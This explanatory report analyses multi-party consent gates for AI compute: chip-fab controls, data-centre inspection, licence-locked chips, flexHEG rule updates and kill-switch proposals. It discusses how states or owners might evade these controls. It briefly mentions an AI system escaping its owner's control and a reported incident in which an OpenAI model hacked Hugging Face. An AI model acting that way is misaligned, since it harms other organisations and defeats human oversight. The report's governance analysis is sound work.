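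A two-person rule would have forbidden such solitary work, and the case started a debate over whether high-containment laboratories should adopt one. Two expert bodies reviewed the wider problem of dangerous insiders in 2009. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, opposed vetting and monitoring scientists through a new national programme like the one for people who handle nuclear weapons. It thought the burden on research was not justified, because there was too little evidence that such a programme would stop an insider. It preferred to strengthen local leadership and encourage staff to report worrying behaviour.

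A committee of the National Research Council also emphasized trust and responsibility within laboratories. It warned against relying on counts of vials, because microbes multiply. Neither body made a universal two-person rule one of its main recommendations.

A two-person rule is less useful in a laboratory than in a bank because a scientist can grow more of a pathogen from a tiny sample. Bank staff will find a stolen bundle of notes missing at the next count, but a scientist can take a trace of a culture and leave a flask that looks untouched. To prevent this, the second person would have to watch the first one's hands for hours and understand the experiment well enough to notice something wrong.

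A two-person rule means a colleague can help after a needle injury or a torn suit, but it also exposes another person to the pathogen. Cameras avoid that exposure and cost less, but somebody has to watch the footage in time to act. A two-person rule seems reasonable for the most dangerous work, where the risk of an accident may be reason enough to have a colleague present. In a laboratory where two scientists spend the day on separate experiments, the rule would probably add expense without much supervision.

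## Which AI facilities would be gated, and what would the gates check?

Proposals for AI put gates at the fabs that make AI chips, the data centres that house them, and the companies that train models on them. Only a few of these gates exist.

| Gate | What it checks | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban on the most advanced lithography machines | Whether the buyer is in China | The Dutch government | In use |
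| Remote shut-off for those machines | Nothing, since it only stops them | Apparently the manufacturer | Reported by the press, but the manufacturer declined to comment |
| Production line locked to one chip design | Whether the line is making the approved design | An international body | Proposed |
| Inspectors in data centres | The size and methods of a training run | The US and Chinese governments | Proposed |
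| Re-running a sample of a data centre's work | Whether the operator's records are true | Rival governments | Proposed, and needs years of research |
| Two-person access to model weights | Whether a second person agrees | The AI company's own staff | In use at Anthropic as of 2025 |

### Why proposals start with fabs

Fabs are an attractive place for a gate because few companies are involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. By comparison, each item on the main international control list for nuclear equipment with both civilian and military uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

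Lithography is the narrowest step. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. Its newest model costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

The next steps are almost as concentrated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are from its "five-nanometre" generation, which probably only two or three plants can make. Two or three companies also dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

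China can partly get around its lack of EUV machines. Its chipmaker SMIC has made seven-nanometre chips with older equipment by printing several patterns on the same wafer. This method is costly, produces more defective chips, and becomes less competitive at five nanometres and below, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). But a government that badly wanted chips might accept the waste, so a gate on EUV machines can make unmonitored AI chips scarce and expensive without eliminating them.

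Following chips from the factory is also easier than finding them later. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because secret sites may be hard to detect and several small ones may be able to train a model together.

The Dutch export ban is the main gate on this equipment today. A draft treaty in a paper by Scher and colleagues would go much further. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's executive council, would both have to agree to any sale of AI chipmaking equipment, even between member states. Members could normally still sell each other the chips themselves. The stricter rule for equipment makes sense because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a country that bought the machines and then left the treaty could make chips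 for much longer. Production would also stop at any fab that inspectors couldn't monitor.

Taiwan's uncertain legal status complicates any such treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a separate agreement with the agency and the United States.

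### A production line that makes only one design

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a detailed system of checks for a fab. They are mainly concerned with a special security processor that would accompany each AI chip and enforce rules on its use. If someone added a flaw to this processor at the factory, every AI chip that relied on it would be vulnerable. Their main safeguards are:

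1. The machines on the production line make only the approved design. Each machine needs authorisation from a representative of an international body before it can make anything else.
2. Cameras watch the line, and inspectors are always on site, for example one from each major bloc of countries. The fab also checks its staff for links to intelligence agencies.
3. A separate party tests every processor, and a random draw decides which testing site receives it.
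4. Inspectors take a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. They feed these devices unusual inputs, check that they disable themselves when somebody tampers with them, and compare detailed images of the chips with the design.
5. Each customer receives a random mix of devices, so nobody can arrange to buy a whole batch of compromised ones.

Only the lock on the machines stops production before it starts, and it depends on one representative. The resident inspectors can watch and report but have no veto. Each bloc might fear that the other had bribed or threatened the representative, so requiring approval from both blocs would be sensible, as with the dual-key weapons in Europe.

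A lithography machine prints whatever pattern is on its mask, a plate that carries the chip design, so the lock would have to recognise approved masks. Aarne and Petrie don't explain how it would do this. The lock would suit a dedicated production line much better than a fab that makes AI chips, phone chips and many other designs, where the representative would have to approve changes all the time.

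Randomly choosing which site tests each chip adds a lot of protection for little money. Suppose an attacker controls one of five testing sites and has ten bad chips. If the attacker could choose the site, all ten would go to the one they control. With random routing, the chance of that is about one in ten million.

Aarne and Petrie think that even an imperfect version of these safeguards would make the factory a harder target than chips that have already reached a customer. That is plausible if the safeguards are independent. Several checks should have stopped the airmen who flew live warheads to Louisiana in 2007, but each checker relied on the others. Aarne and Petrie would test for this kind of weakness by inviting outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to attack the production process and rewarding those who succeed.

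### What a sample of one in 1,000 can catch

If inspectors test a random share p of all devices, each bad device has a probability of 1 − p of escaping the sample. All n bad devices escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote but mislabel it as the probability that *none* of the bad devices is in the sample. Their example is still correct. Inspectors who check one in every 1,000 devices have a 63% chance of finding at least one device from a batch of 1,000 bad ones.

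This assumes that every test finds the flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by fully imaging only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors image one in ten of them, a flaw that only imaging can reveal faces a sampling rate of one in 10,000:

| Bad devices | Chance of catching at least one, if every test finds the flaw | Chance if only imaging finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
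| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

Sampling is a strong defence against training a large model in secret, because that takes a large number of compromised devices. But Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and sampling would almost certainly miss that device.

Testing more devices helps, but the cost rises quickly because checking that a device disables itself probably ruins it. For a 95% chance of catching a batch of 100, inspectors would have to test about one device in 34. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $31,000 in 2025. At that price, testing one device in 1,000 would use up $31 million worth of devices for every million made, and testing one in 34 would use up more than $900 million worth.

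A lower rate may still deter a government. Aarne and Petrie assume that other countries would retaliate against a cheat, and a 9.5% chance of discovery could be too high for a state with a lot to lose.

### Switching off lithography machines from a distance

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. According to the story, which the Taipei Times (2024) carried, American officials had raised the danger with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. ASML then assured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines off remotely, and the Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion.

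All of this came from anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TNW (2024) found a statement on ASML's website that its software "steers and controls" its lithography systems. That makes a remote shut-off plausible but doesn't confirm one exists. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable". He may have meant a remote shut-off, but a fab would also stop working without its foreign suppliers.

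A remote shut-off differs from a gate that requires consent because the machine keeps running until somebody sends a command. If the invader cut the connection first, the command might never arrive and the shut-off would fail open. The machines' dependence on maintenance is probably a better safeguard. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, so the machines fail closed if ASML stops cooperating. However, some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves, which may keep the machines running slightly longer.

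In June 2026, the US Commerce Department publicly raised the question of whether ASML can keep track of its machines when it told the company it suspected that one had reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any component specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). Gilli and colleagues noted in July that nobody had published evidence for the suspicion.

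All About Industries' *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China* describes company documents listing 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 out of service, none of them in China. ASML says it can automatically detect interruptions, unusual behaviour and lost connections. It also says that customers can't take apart, move and restart a roughly 180-ton machine without its help.

This is strong protection for the 314 machines in operation. The 26 out of service presumably no longer send a signal, so somebody has to check in person that they are still in place and that nobody has removed their parts.

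Even a stolen machine might not be enough to start production. Gilli and colleagues argue that it could teach Chinese engineers a good deal about individual components, but would not give them the experience, supplier relationships and maintenance skills needed to build and run such machines competitively. Former ASML engineers have reportedly helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype by studying older machines, so these obstacles may weaken over time.

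### Data centres with inspectors inside

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would stop countries from developing superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at all cognitive tasks, until they could do so safely. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a monitored facility. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, had a fast connection between them, or worked together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists.

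The treaty would then regulate training runs according to the total number of operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the upper limit allows. Any new general-purpose model the inspectors considered approving would therefore be much smaller than today's best.

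Before a run in the middle range, the developer would have to show all its code and training data and estimate the number of operations. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and either of them could demand changes or refuse the run. The treaty's technical body could later pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

This is a two-of-two gate whose approvers work for rival governments. Either could refuse a harmless training run to hold the other country back, and the article on training gives the developer no right of appeal. The closest provision to emergency access lets the head of the technical body change the size limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless both governments agree to keep it.

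The approval is also a rule, not an interlock, so an American company could physically start a run without the Chinese inspector's signature, although the inspector would see and report this. A technical lock would need controls on the chips themselves, which are a later goal of the draft treaty. The treaty does fail closed in one respect. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off and let the inspectors check that they stay off.

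The limit of 16 chips fits the limits on training fairly well. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. However, a hundred such groups could together perform 10^24 operations in about a week if they cooperated efficiently. Their chips would cost around $50 million, which a government or a large company could afford. The treaty would count the cooperating groups as a single group, but inspectors would first have to find them. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

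Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a training run of about 1.2 × 10^22 operations could match one of 10^24 today, and 16 undeclared chips could finish it in nine days. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, probably its most intrusive provision.

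Resident inspectors have many precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents like these show only that such monitoring is possible, not that it would work for AI. A camera pointed at a rack of chips can't show what they are calculating, although a seal can show that nobody has opened a container.

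Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty but say that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

### Checking a data centre's work without reading it

A government is unlikely to show a rival the code its army or intelligence service runs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore looked for ways to check a data centre's work without revealing its secrets. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that small, scattered data centres could train large models almost as efficiently as big ones, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that treaties would cover even secret military uses.

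They conclude that governments can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one of their schemes, data centres would install hardware built only for verification, and the governments involved would set up a shared data centre that all of them had checked and could trust with confidential work.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a shared site of this kind could help:

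1. The operator of an ordinary data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done.
2. The verifier picks some of the jobs in the register, and the shared data centre runs parts of them again.
3. If the results match, the verifier has reason to trust the register. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

The last step is harder for larger data centres. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. In a 30-day month, that is 39% of the capacity of a data centre with 1,000 H100s, but only 3.9% with 10,000 and 0.39% with 100,000. The operator of the largest site would therefore have to account for more than 99.6% of its chips' time. Breakdowns and idle periods could easily exceed the remaining 0.4%, so the operator would need a way to prove that chips reported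 as idle were not in use.

A data centre that rival governments both trust is "a tall order", according to Scher and Thiergart. Re-running jobs also finds violations only after they have started, so it would act as a gate only if chips needed a clean record to keep working.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Training a model across many chips means moving huge amounts of data between them, while answering users' questions in text requires much less. A data centre could give each group of 128 chips fast internal connections and a very slow link to everything outside. The chips could still run a finished model but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. This would be an interlock. Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would have to check that nobody added cables.

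At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a group of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about three months without help from outside. The slow link would prevent the training of a model on the scale of GPT-4, but a treaty with a limit of 10^24 operations would also need smaller groups or some check on what each group was doing.

### Who can open a finished model?

After training, the main thing to protect is the file of weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its new security measures included two-party authorisation for access to model weights.

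This is similar to dual control of a bank vault, except that a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. The company's software also has to load the weights onto many chips to serve customers. Two people can't approve every load, so the software needs standing permission. An insider who could alter the software might be able to copy the weights without a colleague's approval, so changes to it need a second approver too.

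Anthropic also said that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than nine days at ten megabits per second. The limit gives security staff time to notice the theft even if both approvers have been deceived, though it is less useful if the thief can carry the weights out on a disk.

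RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. According to Belfield, a company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, and no AI company had reached that level by September 2024. The highest levels are meant to withstand state attacks. Two-person approval helps most against a lone insider but would not be enough against a state, whose hackers might take over both approvers' computers or show them a false request, as the thieves did to Bybit's signers.

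Two employees of the same company are also unlikely to stop its leaders from doing something reckless. Belfield suggested bringing in an outside approver. Regulators could begin by requiring a risk assessment before the largest training runs and later require their approval, as they do for rocket launches. They could also use independent tests to decide whether a company may release a model. That decision would matter most when a company planned to publish the weights, because it couldn't recall downloaded copies.

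## How could a chip or a training run be made to need several parties' consent?

Sastry and colleagues proposed that several parties share the "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. Each party would have a digital vote or veto, and the AI chips would start a job only after every required party had signed it with a cryptographic key. The signers might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say that only extreme scenarios may justify it.

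The precedent for a chip that needs several parties' consent is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on nuclear weapons. A chip could go further than checking a code by checking three signatures separately and starting only if all three are valid. Belfield suggests that the countries that produce advanced AI chips could agree to require this feature in every such chip.

Nobody has built a system that makes a chip or a training run need several parties' consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step readiness scale and puts shared control of training runs on the lowest step. The open questions include who keeps the keys, who chooses the signers, what happens when a signer doesn't respond, and how much delay the signatures would add.

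A delay at the start is probably the smallest of these problems, since waiting a day adds little to an eleven-week run. But engineers often stop long runs to fix faults or change settings, and every change needs a new round of approvals if the signatures cover the exact code. If the parties sign only a general description, the developer can change more than they intended.

Signers also need to know what they are approving, but the details may be trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim about a run is true without revealing anything else, but say this needs more research. Alternatively, the parties could agree on a rule once and let the hardware check each job against it.

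### How an operating licence works

An operating licence is a signed, expiring message without which a chip refuses to work or works only in a limited way. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes one version:

1. The chip generates a large random number, called a nonce, and its owner passes the number to an authoriser.
2. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that number.
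3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops. It also starts from zero every time it powers on.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing a licence, because the chip won't generate the same number again. Suppose a million chips each had 10,000 separate circuits, each of which needed two licences a day for five years. Authorisers would sign about 36 trillion numbers, and the chance that a new one matched any of them would be about one in 10^25. The owner can't forge a licence by taking the chip apart either, because the public key inside can check signatures but can't make them.

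An "off" command would be much weaker than a licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. Blocking a licence only makes the chip stop sooner, so a licence-based gate fails closed, unlike the reported remote shut-off for lithography machines.

The chip can check a licence offline, so it doesn't need a permanent internet connection. Petrie suggests making licences last for days to leave time to send new ones by satellite or on a disk if the network fails. An expired licence needn't stop the chip completely, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) favours such limits because a full shutdown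 would also disrupt harmless work on the same system.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in a footnote to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an owner with a licence that allows a set number of operations could secretly leave chips idle and save the allowance for a large job later. A secure clock inside the device would prevent this by making the licence expire on a fixed date, even if the chip had sat idle.

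None of this requires more than one authoriser. Petrie and colleagues say that the chip could accept a licence from any one of a set of governments, or require a majority or all of them to sign. The choice determines who can stop the chips as well as who can run them. With three governments:

| Signatures required | Governments needed to keep the chips running | Governments needed to stop them |
|---|---|---|
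| Any one | 1 | 3 |
| A majority | 2 | 2 |
| All | 3 | 1 |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents licensing as a future option, either if the risks justify it or for actors whom governments trust less. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), current chips have no such licensing, and manufacturers could add it only to those that already have suitable firmware (the built-in software that runs a device).

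### Ten thousand locks on one chip

If a single circuit checks the licence, an attacker has to defeat only that circuit. Petrie therefore proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block checks its own licence and controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. If a block has no valid licence, that part fails and the chip's results are wrong.

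A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures and about 70 for the random number generator. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of them.

An attacker would have to bypass the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If each attempt succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting past all 10,000 blocks is about one in 22,000. Petrie says in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that the attacker must defeat a majority, which would be much easier. How many blocks the attacker must defeat depends on how much of the chip's work can avoid the remaining ones, so Petrie recommends auditing the layout to make sure every path runs through several blocks.

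The calculation also fails if one flaw affects every block, just as adding approvers doesn't help when one forged order fools them all. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on the same chip, including some that use no cryptography.

If ten thousand blocks all accept the same key, only one approver is needed. Someone who stole the key could license every chip that accepts it, and destroying every copy would eventually stop all those chips. Petrie proposes giving each batch of chips a different key, keeping backups in several places, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key.

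That last safeguard would put the shared consent outside the chip, much as SecureDNA's servers each hold a share of one key. Governments could then replace a signer without changing the hardware. But the owner would see only a valid signature and couldn't tell whether three governments had agreed or one had collected all the shares. If the chip checked separate signatures, the owner could see who had signed, but a public key built into the circuit couldn't be changed during the life of the chip. Petrie leaves to future work both consent from several parties and licences that cover only an approved job. The basic design licenses a chip to operate and doesn't check what it computes.

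### A processor that checks the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would add that check. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor would monitor the data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the outside world, and could block work that breaks the rules. It is the security processor whose production Aarne and Petrie want international inspectors to watch.

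If somebody tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys inside. It could also blow thousands of microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

The processors would work together to enforce, for example, a limit on the size of a training run. Each would keep a log of how many operations every chip has contributed to the data it holds, and send the log along with any data it passes on. Suppose chip X performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip Y, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, X would add 3,000 to its original 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. The log instead has separate entries of 2,000 for X and 1,000 for Y, which add up to 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log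 covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

A developer might try to get around the limit by stopping just below it, saving the model and loading it again as the start of a "new" run. The processors could respond by delaying any outside data that no auditor had vouched for. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne say 30, which seems to count a wait before the first run.)

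Rules like these will need to change as AI develops, so the important decision is who can change them. When an update arrives, the guarantee processor checks its signatures against a list of authorised approvers. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list, counts each approver only once, and installs the update if at least k of the n approvers have signed. Petrie and Aarne would require fewer signatures for minor adjustments than for major ones.

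An update could also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures required. That helps if a new government joins, but it makes the threshold much more important. If any two of three governments could pass any update, they could remove the third from the list.

### Who has to agree?

Aarne and Petrie suggest a simple arrangement for an international agreement. A few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and all of them must sign every change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and the devices lock if nothing replaces it. A majority of approvers can extend the current rules if they can't all agree on new ones.

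The expiry date exists because owners might otherwise never install stricter rules, and it can be extended so that a failed negotiation doesn't shut down every device. Suppose there are three blocs, A, B and C, and the current rules allow training runs of up to 10^26 operations. After a worrying experiment, A and B want to lower the limit to 10^25.

If extending the old rules also takes all three signatures, C can refuse to sign anything until A shares its best model. If C is still refusing when the three months run out, the chips stop everywhere, including in C. The threat is most convincing if C has few chips to lose. With 70% of the chips in A, 20% in B and 10% in C, A would lose seven times as much computing as C in a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie worry even more about a bloc that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and keep working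 while its rivals stood idle.

If two signatures are enough for an extension, A and B can keep the chips running without C. They still can't lower the limit, so C succeeds if it only wanted to keep the old rules. A and B can also use the same threat against C by refusing to extend the rules until C makes a concession. This would stop their own chips too, but they may be better able to wait.

If one signature is enough, no bloc can coerce the others by withholding its signature, but any bloc can cheat. After all three agree to the limit of 10^25, A could secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed, and A could keep training models ten times larger than the agreement allowed.

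| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Blocs that must conspire to keep the old rules secretly | Blocs that must refuse in order to lock every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to four, or n + 1 for n approvers. Changing the number of signatures therefore only trades protection against secret extensions for protection against hostage-taking. Adding approvers would improve both. With five approvers and three required signatures, either kind of abuse would take three approvers. But all five would have to agree on any new rule, which would take longer and let the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules could be.

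Aarne and Petrie suggest two further defences against secret extensions. First, chips could prove to outsiders which version of the rules they were running, although a cheat might hide some chips in a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit. Second, each approver could keep its signing key in a guarantee processor that numbered every signature and would not sign two conflicting sets of rules. The details of this second defence still need research.

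A majority could instead approve new rules as well as extensions. A and B could then pass the lower limit over C's objection, but they could also write a rule that slowed only the type of chip that C used. This abuse would be more tempting than a general shutdown because A and B would lose nothing by it. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules. They put the number at n − k, but it should be one more, since the other states would otherwise have the k votes they need. They also see a possible benefit in letting a large majority overrule a state that is using AI to gain too much power.

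### The case for accepting the veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting any approver stop the whole industry. Advanced AI could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so it may be reasonable to require the consent of every major party before development continues. They think this would be more practical if the veto covered only research chips, with separate rules for chips that run existing models for hospitals or businesses.

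The appeal of requiring several parties' consent depends on what happens when they disagree. If the old rules continue, the approver least worried about AI gets its way, because it can block anything stricter. If the chips stop, the most cautious approver gets its way, which someone who thinks the next large training run might be catastrophic should prefer. But the chips would stop whether an approver refused out of fear of a catastrophe or to win a trade dispute, and the second motive seems at least as likely in ordinary times.

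A "baseline ruleset" would limit the damage when a chip's current rules or licence expire. It is a permanent set of uses that the chip would still allow, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. It might allow any use of a group of chips too small to be dangerous, as long as the group had only a slow connection to the outside. It might also allow specific jobs that the authorities had already signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place.

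In the example, C's refusal would then stop new research in all three blocs while approved models kept running. Aarne and Petrie think this could make the extension rule unnecessary. Most chips that only run models might never need a licence.

Nobody can reliably change the baseline later. If it contains a bug, an owner who benefits from the bug can decline to install the fix. An approved model may turn out to be more dangerous than anyone realised, and a state that could approve its own jobs might use that power to escape the international rules. The permitted level is also hard to choose, because a generous one limits what the agreement can control and a strict one is hardly better than a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of the technology. Even with a baseline, they doubt that major states would accept indefinitely losing their ability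 to do frontier research.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", which lets rules become looser but never stricter. It needs no forced updates, because owners will gladly install a rule that gives them more freedom. But the rules would have to start out very strict, and they can imagine governments accepting that only after a major incident.

Their most serious doubt is about enforcement itself. If an agreement only lets states check on each other, everyone can respond quickly when one of them cheats. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that finds a way around them may gain a large lead while its rivals' chips still obey. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show when cheating pays. Set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let W be the value of winning, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the cheat's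 chance of winning if it doesn't. Cooperation is stable when

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only for a state with more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56%. A secret flaw that unlocked thousands of chips at once could easily raise a state's chances that much. In the model, losing to a rival is as bad as a nuclear war, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic and can make cheating look less attractive than it is.

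### Changing the rules in an emergency

An owner who had just installed the old rules could keep using them for three months before they expired and a new rule applied. That is long enough to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's with 10,000 H100 chips.

David "davidad" Dalrymple, who came up with the original idea for flexHEG, argued in a 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, that approvers should be able to update the rules perhaps every ten minutes, so that they could respond to an AI catastrophe while it was happening. One government or a small group could start the system and add other approvers later without replacing the hardware. Updates could also permanently block certain kinds of future rules, which would reassure owners. The approvers would have to publish their policies, except for some confidential test data, and would have no secret way to shut an owner down. Chips in isolated data centres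 could receive updates through a link that carries data only inwards.

Fast updates would help most when the owner wants them, for instance because an AI system has escaped the owner's control. An uncooperative owner can block a new rule until the old one expires. Under Dalrymple's proposal, the approvers could force a change on such an owner within ten minutes only if they let every set of rules expire after ten minutes. Any break in the connection longer than that would then stop the chips, which is why Petrie prefers licences that last for days.

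People would also struggle to keep up, because governments can't negotiate a change in ten minutes. They would have to authorise officials or software in advance to sign certain changes. A sensible agreement might let one or two approvers impose a restriction that lapsed after a day, but require all of them to agree before loosening the rules or making the restriction permanent. A false alarm would then mean losing a day's work. The agreement would also have to limit how often each approver could impose a restriction, or they could renew it every day and use it as another veto.

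A bipartisan US bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use without another party's consent. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, reports that the bill followed an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, and the department could order them slowed down or shut off. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports fines of up to $20 million a day.

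One department would decide, but it might need help from several companies to carry out the decision. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* that a switch can act on anything from a single chip to a whole data centre, and that someone other than the model's developer may control it. Officials would first have to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive switch that would stop it, and reach the people who could use that switch. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would give the order and what would justify it.

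Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable chips would protect chip owners from abuse by a single government. Ansari found proposals of this kind but no detailed design. Under such a rule, chips would keep running until the last required government agreed to disable them, which is the opposite default from a shared start switch.

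## Would building consent checks into chips make them less secure?

Opponents of gates on AI chips can also point to a precedent, exceptional access, which would let governments read encrypted communications. The US government tried to introduce it in the 1990s, and many leading cryptographers still think it would have made everyone less safe. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, makes the same argument against kill switches. The argument is strong against wiretaps, but it applies better to some chip gates than to others, because most of the proposed gates don't read any data.

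### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls well enough to defeat the wiretaps of the time. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the government feared criminals would buy the device. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper, and officials persuaded AT&T to use it instead.

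Every Clipper chip had its own secret key of 80 binary digits, and the government kept a copy in two parts. NIST, the standards agency, held one part and a division of the Treasury held the other, so this was a two-of-two gate. Suppose a shorter key, 1011, is split the same way. A computer picks a random number of the same length, say 0110, for the first agency. The second agency gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the random number differs from the key. Comparing the two parts in the same way gives back 1011, but either part alone could belong to any key.

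Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe how a wiretap would work:

1. At the start of a call, each device sends an extra block of data. It contains the chip's serial number and the key to that call, which only the chip's own key can unlock.
2. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap record the call and use a special decoder to read the serial number.
3. They send the number to both agencies with proof of their authority. A government lawyer must also confirm that the wiretap is lawful.
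4. Officers from each agency bring their part of the key on a disk. The decoder combines the parts and unlocks the call.
5. Investigators erase the key when their authority ends and send both agencies confirmation.

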